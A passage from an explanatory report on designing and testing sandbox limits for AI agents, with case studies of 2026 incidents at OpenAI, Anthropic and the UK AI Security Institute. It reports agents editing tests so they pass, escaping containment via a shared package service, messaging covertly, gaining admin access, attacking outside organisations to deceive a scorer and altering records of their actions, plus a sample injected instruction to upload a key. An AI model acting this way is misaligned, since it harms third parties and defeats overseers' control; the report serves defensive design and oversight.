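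The full record would run to many thousands of lines. An invented summary of the 20 runs might look like this:

```
RUNS  ACTION   TARGET                               RESULT
20    read     /work/shop                           allowed
18    write    /work/shop/src                       allowed
 6    write    /work/shop/tests                     allowed
20    write    /work/shop/node_modules              allowed
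 1    write    /work/shop/.git/hooks                allowed
 3    read     /home/agent/.ssh/id_ed25519 (decoy)  allowed
20    connect  packages.internal                    allowed
20    connect  localhost:5432 (test database)       allowed
 2    connect  api.payments.example                 refused
```

The team can't simply permit everything on this list. Each unexpected line needs an explanation:

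- **Edits to tests:** In six runs, the agent changed the tests as well as the code, so they may have passed without a real repair. The team makes the tests read-only and has the agent report any it thinks are mistaken.
- **The decoy key:** The agent opened the key while searching the home folder for a settings file. None of the repairs needed it.
- **The Git hook:** A package's install script wrote the hook. The repairs work without it.
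- **The payment service:** Two tests tried to contact a real payment company. The team replaces the company's service with a local imitation.
- **Packages:** The agent needs the registry and write access to `node_modules`, the package folder, only while it installs packages.

The resulting policy has separate rules for installing packages and repairing code:

```
INSTALL   read     /work/shop, system programs and libraries
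          write    /work/shop/node_modules, /tmp
          connect  packages.internal

REPAIR    read     /work/shop, system programs and libraries
          write    /work/shop/src, /tmp
          connect  localhost:5432

BOTH      refuse everything else
```

Splitting the job also reduces the risk that Codex has with Prettier. Under the policy above, the agent can't alter programs in the package folder while it repairs code, but a malicious package could still alter them during the install.

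Next, the team repeats the repairs under the mechanism it plans to release. Some will probably fail. For example, the test runner may keep temporary results inside `node_modules`, and the summary didn't distinguish these from installed packages. The team should move those results to `/tmp`, since making the whole folder writable again would reopen the gap. The mechanism can cause failures too. With bubblewrap, an empty network namespace has its own `localhost`, so the agent can't reach a database running outside the namespace. The team would have to start the database inside it.

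Finally, a script inside the sandbox attempts the forbidden actions, including changing a test and connecting to a server the team has set up on a second test machine. The team should first run the script without the policy to confirm that every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, a connection might fail only because the server is down, and the team would wrongly credit the policy.

A fixed script doesn't show how the agent reacts to obstacles. Karliner recommends testing what happens when the task is blocked, a tool fails or untrusted content includes instructions meant to redirect the agent. Here, the team could break the package registry, or have a test's error message include an instruction to upload the decoy key. He would require evidence from such tests before deployment, and again before each extension of the agent's access.

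### Why a log is not a list of needs

A log records what the agent used, which may be more than it needed. An agent looking for one setting may search the whole home folder because that takes a single command. If the team copied the log into the policy, the policy would allow access to the whole folder. To find out whether the agent needs a particular kind of access, the team has to remove it and run the task again.

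The log may also omit things users will ask for. Suppose 5% of future tasks require something unusual, such as a second database. If the test tasks are a random sample of future ones, the chance that none of the 20 test tasks requires it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 60 test tasks, the chance is about 5%. In general, *n* test tasks will miss a requirement found in a fraction *q* of tasks with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The real chance of missing something is probably higher, because old failures from one project are not a random sample of what customers will want.

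Refusals also keep some of the agent's needs out of the log. When the payment connection failed, the test stopped, so the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next. Models also behave differently from run to run, and a new version may solve the same problem with different commands.

For these reasons, the policy will still be incomplete at release. Users need a way to request an exception, because some will switch the sandbox off if that is their only remedy. The team should review the requests and turn the common ones into narrow rules.

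### What happened with other software

Like coding agents, web browsers run code from strangers on a computer full of private files. When Google released Chrome in 2008, it confined the code that displays web pages to restricted processes. Mozilla's Firefox ran its interface and web pages in a single process, and many of its add-ons relied on direct access to both. Mozilla began separating the interface from web pages in 2009, suspended the work in 2011, and didn't start moving ordinary users to the new design until 2016. In 2017 it dropped the old type of add-on, partly because it was incompatible with the new design.

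This supports the claim that broad access is hard to withdraw once outsiders build on it. But Google started with a new browser, while Mozilla had to convert an old one without losing its users, so the order of decisions isn't the only difference between them. Chrome's early limits were also incomplete. At launch, plug-ins such as Flash ran outside the sandbox because they were built to run with full access, and Google was still tightening the design ten years later.

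Many engineers would explain Firefox's difficulties with the rule that problems become harder to fix the longer they remain. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested this rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect arose and was removed. Comparing the time per defect across phases showed no consistent or substantial increase for defects that had waited longer.

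Menzies and colleagues also traced the evidence for the rule and found that nearly every citation led back to a 1981 book and related work. One report listed nine sources for the rising cost of errors, but only one of them used real project data. Even so, the professional programmers they surveyed agreed with a version of the rule more strongly than with any of the other ten they rated.

The study has limitations that matter here. It covers only defects fixed before delivery, so it doesn't measure the effort of changing something customers already depend on. Most of the projects were small, with about seven people on a typical team. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that developed it. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation.

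Menzies and colleagues also describe an older study of a million-line missile defence system, where the cost of fixes rose only slowly. The software engineer Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book popularised the rule, attributed this to a process that dealt early with risks in the system's basic design.

This suggests that some mistakes in an agent's limits are easier to fix late than others. A missing path or domain in a policy is like an ordinary defect, which a developer can usually correct in minutes at any stage. Decisions about which process holds the credentials, or whether outside tools run inside the boundary, are more like Firefox's single process. Other people's work comes to depend on them, so it is better to settle them before anyone outside the team builds on the agent. This inference rests on two browsers and a study of ordinary software, and it may not hold for agents.

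Researchers could test the effect of timing directly by giving similar teams the same agent to develop and having half of them set limits before the first run and half afterwards. They would compare the damage the agents caused, the time spent on rework and the number of teams whose limits were still on at release. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison.

*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a related experiment in which a small model looked for 11 hidden backdoors in a program of about 500 lines. The model found 6 in an ordinary version of the code, and 10 in a version that followed strict coding rules, when it also had a tool for looking up documentation. The experiment did not test whether it matters when the rules are introduced, and the rules governed how code is written rather than what an agent can access. Winninger calls the results preliminary,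 and an earlier version of the model's instructions had reversed the effect.

### OpenAI's proposal to argue for containment before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a formal version of choosing limits before testing. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most advanced). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well, so the model is already acting as an agent before its release.

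OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. OpenAI would require the argument earlier, during training. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

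The argument has to cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. For containment, OpenAI suggests strengthening both the sandboxes and the research systems that host them. Developers should then test the containment by having versions of the model saved during training try to break out. They should analyze the safety of this test before running it, and fix any gaps it exposes. They should also attack every service the model could contact, including any stored copy of the web.

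The proposal gives several people the power to stop a run. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that a colleague from outside the training team writes a report looking for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to respond. The senior leaders who review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.

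OpenAI had already accepted part of this principle. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, required safeguards during development regardless of release plans, but only once a model had reached the "Critical" level of capability. The new guidelines would apply to every frontier reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express notes that they don't cover internal or external deployment.

Under the proposal, the outer boundary comes first, but the proposal also depends on tests, because nobody can argue convincingly for a sandbox that no one has attacked. Engadget reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to pass messages to one another by timing how quickly a processor loaded data. A review on paper could easily have missed that channel. OpenAI says it has fixed the virtual machine flaws and now monitors for attempts by models to collaborate.

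In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on lists of known risks. He would also treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if the sandbox stopped it, which the guidelines don't appear to do. A team with a much smaller agent could adopt that rule by investigating every blocked action in its log, even if it did no harm.

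## What do early releases and tests show about the order of decisions?

The published cases show that choosing an agent's limits before its first tests helps only if somebody checks that the limits work and responds when they don't. In the two most serious cases, at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers had decided in advance that the agents should have no internet access, but the agents reached the internet anyway. The cases do not establish whether developers should choose limits before or after the first tests.

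Two of the cases are products and three are laboratory tests. The tests matter because they are often the first time a new model acts as an agent, when its developers know least about what it will do.

| Case | Limits at first use | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, February 2025 | Approval prompts | An optional operating-system sandbox, then automatic approvals |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | A virtual machine around the whole agent | Main loop moved to the host |
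| OpenAI's research models, May 2026 | Containers without direct internet access | Virtual machines, two network layers and more monitoring |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, from January 2026 | Network isolation planned but not in force | Checks before each test and live blocking |
| UK AI Security Institute's test, reported August 2026 | Internet access allowed on purpose | Later tests offline |

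(Codex on Windows is a similar case, since OpenAI released it with a weak network limit and began offering a stronger one within months.)

### Claude Code: prompts first, a sandbox later

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a program that ran directly on the developer's machine, with no container or virtual machine by default. Its main limit was the approval prompt, though Anthropic let a few commands it considered safe, such as `echo` and `cat`, run without one.

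Anthropic reports that users approved 93% of requests. Most of the requests were probably fine, so this figure doesn't show how often the prompts failed. Measuring that would require the share of harmful requests that users approved, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Anthropic released the sandbox as an optional research preview on 20 October 2025, about eight months after the first release. The 84% fall in prompts comes from Anthropic's internal use, a detail missing from its later account, so customers' results may differ. The figure measures interruptions rather than damage, and Anthropic gives no count of harmful actions before and after the change.

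Claude Code's sandbox is still off by default. This fits the argument that broad access is hard to take back once people have built habits around it. But Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason, and there are other reasons, such as bubblewrap being missing or unable to start on some Linux machines.

By May 2026, Anthropic had also added auto mode, which uses a classifier to block overeager actions (those that go beyond what the user wanted). The classifier misses about 17% of these actions and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 commands are overeager, a rate invented for illustration. At Anthropic's error rates, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and let about 2 through. It would also block about 40 harmless commands, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. The user would be interrupted far less often than with prompts, but something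 else would have to limit the damage from the overeager commands that get through.

Claude Code's limits therefore came in the order that favours learning from use. Anthropic learned from users how often people approve requests and which interruptions they could do without. It could have foreseen part of the problem, since Saltzer and Schroeder had warned in 1975 about protection that people can't routinely use correctly. Because Anthropic learned this way, many developers relied for months on a limit that it had already seen weaken.

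### Claude Cowork: a virtual machine first, then a partial retreat

Cowork, by contrast, started with the whole agent running inside a virtual machine when Anthropic released it in January 2026. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop to the host because the agent had been unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. According to Anthropic, Claude can now respond when that happens and help the user fix the problem.

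Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network addresses that Claude's code can reach. That is reasonable for shell commands, but a flaw in the loop's own code is now on the user's computer instead of inside the virtual machine, so that code needs more careful review than before. Anthropic routes the agent's tool calls through proxies that enforce rules on files and the network and can inspect what a tool returns before the model reads it.

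Anthropic also moved the local tool servers to the host. It treats them like any other software a user might install and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

Loosening Cowork's limits seems to have been easier than tightening Claude Code's, because Anthropic could move one component without asking users to give anything up. But starting with strict limits did not make the policy correct. An approved domain let an attacker receive a user's files, and Anthropic learned of this only from an outsider's report. The virtual machine was a sound early choice, but the network rules needed correction after people outside the team examined them.

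Cowork is also not a pure example of choosing limits first, because Anthropic by then had almost a year of experience with Claude Code, including evidence that people stop reading prompts. In that sense, Claude Code served as a prototype for Cowork.

### How OpenAI's agents got around a limit chosen in advance

In May 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. Each agent ran in its own container, and OpenAI controlled network access separately from the container. Many of the training tasks allowed neither internet access nor contact between agents.

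The agents still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, a package service it ran internally. OpenAI gave many of the agents the same Artifactory credentials, and the service had its own internet connection for downloading packages. The limits on both internet access and contact between agents therefore depended on this one service.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report give these dates:

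- **12 May:** An agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes, and the service became a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
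- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI took it offline and found that agents had gained administrator access. It closed the routes it knew about.
- **7 July:** The cybersecurity tests resumed.
- **8 July:** Agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** A security alert led to a wider investigation. OpenAI connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed this on 21 July.

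METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, sent three people to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

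Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents instead looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

OpenAI had chosen the outer boundary before the tests, and says it had tested and validated it. But it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, to measure what the models could do. It also had not applied its products' standing instructions or automatic review of risky actions, and did not run its chain-of-thought monitor, which checks the models' written reasoning, on these tests.

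The response to early signs mattered as much as the original design. OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In early July the company repaired the flaws it had found, but it kept the shared service whose route to the internet made them dangerous. The agents found another flaw in that service within about a day of the restart.

This matters for smaller teams too, because an internal package service is a common way to give a test agent packages without giving it open network access. If the service can forward requests to the internet, it is part of the outer boundary and has to withstand attacks by the agent. A safer version holds a fixed copy of the packages, has no outside connection and starts fresh for each run, so agents can't leave messages in it.

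Since the incident, OpenAI has required high-risk or untrusted code that its models write to run in virtual machines. Separate network controls now apply to this code at the sandbox and across the whole computer cluster. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the shared services that agents can reach. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, it monitors the chain of thought in all training and tests that use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

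OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this is not a fair test of whether the monitor would catch something new. In another experiment after the incident, OpenAI gave the agents the instructions and harness from its products, and their tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of up to 100 or more. With tens of thousands of agents, even that reduction could leave some attacks.

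Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and the new controls were outside that task. Wijk and colleagues, who carried out the assessment, spent six days at OpenAI, read many unredacted records and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

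Their report also describes agents experimenting with altering the records of their own actions, which is a reason for a team to be careful if it writes a policy from logs. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, some entries showed a different command from the one that had run, though always on a small scale.

### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests failed in a simpler way. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments, and in each one Claude had to find a piece of secret text on a simulated network. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, although the instructions said they were not.

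On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In the most serious incident, four runs reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's production data.

Nobody had put the network limit in place, so Claude did not have to defeat it. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of the connection before the tests would have helped. Live monitoring would have helped too. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits. As in OpenAI's tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

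Nobody noticed the three incidents for months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and identified them by the next day. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything either. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

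The letter refers to a delay of about three months, counting from April, but the longest delay was about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

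### What Anthropic changed in August

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Since April it had been strengthening its own systems, for example by blocking all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, but this work had missed evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. A limit that one team has chosen may not be in place at a supplier.

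Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models while it made changes. A classifier now checks its own tests for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation. A review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandboxes to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used several configuration mistakes, but no outside system was compromised as a result.

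Outside testers who work with less restricted models now have to follow these rules:

1. Run each test in a sandbox with no internet access by default, and permit a connection only to the model. Keep the keys for that connection outside the sandbox.
2. Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
3. Before the real test, have the model examine the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape. Supervise this closely, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
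4. Confirm that the task has a solution.
5. State which targets and actions are permitted.
6. Monitor the run continuously, and end it if the model goes beyond what is permitted.

Under these rules, testers set the outer boundary, test the boundary, and only then test the agent. Rule 3 includes a second sandbox because an attempt to escape can be dangerous if it succeeds. Rule 4 reflects experience at both companies, where agents looked elsewhere when they couldn't complete a task.

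Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody misconfigures the network, the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. The instruction would still be valid, though it doesn't enforce anything.

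Anthropic's view of the causes has also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended.

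The tests of possible safeguards support putting the network limit first. The new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour in the incidents, and Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had written that it was in a simulated environment, and the monitor treated this as true. A firewall would have blocked the connection whatever the model wrote.

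### A test with internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute reported its own incident with Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August 2026, from a test in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that the model had to retrieve data from a simulated network. When it couldn't, it attacked a real software project on GitHub, but the attack failed. The institute later found that explicitly telling the model a real person was on the other side did not reduce the rate of attacks.

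The institute decided to run future tests offline. This is the clearest example of testers starting with broad access and narrowing it because of what they saw. Narrowing access was probably easier for the institute than it would be for a company with a product, since nobody depended on the connection for daily work. However, testers can learn less from offline tests about how a model behaves on the real internet.

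### How far these cases can be compared

Comparing Claude Code, which started with weak limits, and Cowork, which started with strong ones, can't show the effect of the order of decisions. The two products also differ in their users and in the access the agent needs, and Cowork came out later, with newer models.

Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* describes an Anthropic test with deliberately flawed sandboxes, in which the newest Claude models misused what they found outside far less often than Mythos 5 did. A weak limit may appear to work only because the model rarely tries to bypass it.

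The laboratory tests also involve unusual agents, which were assigned to break into something and ran with reduced safeguards. Some worked for many hours on problems with no permitted solution. The tests are good evidence of how a boundary can fail under such pressure, but they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would exert it.

Failures are also more likely to become public than tests in which nothing happened. METR (2026) is an exception. It made an initial scan of its own evaluations and, as of 31 August, had no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside. Other organisations may have had uneventful tests they never reported, or incidents they never found. Anthropic looked for incidents of its own only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

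Published totals can mislead too. Anthropic found serious harm in six of the 141,006 runs it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often the limits failed, because a test machine with an open connection has a failed network limit even if the model never uses the connection.

None of the cases shows what the other order would have produced. If Anthropic had launched Claude Code with a sandbox already on, it might have prevented some damage, or it might have blocked so much ordinary work that people turned it off. Anthropic has published no figures that would show which. Anthropic also believes that working isolation would have prevented the 2026 incidents, but this concerns whether the limit was present. It doesn't show when a limit should be chosen, because the developers had already chosen isolation before the tests.

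Better evidence may come from outside investigators. METR agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The investigation could establish who knew about the open connections and when, which would help in judging how quickly a team can correct a limit once tests have begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. METR's report of 5 November concerns how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*
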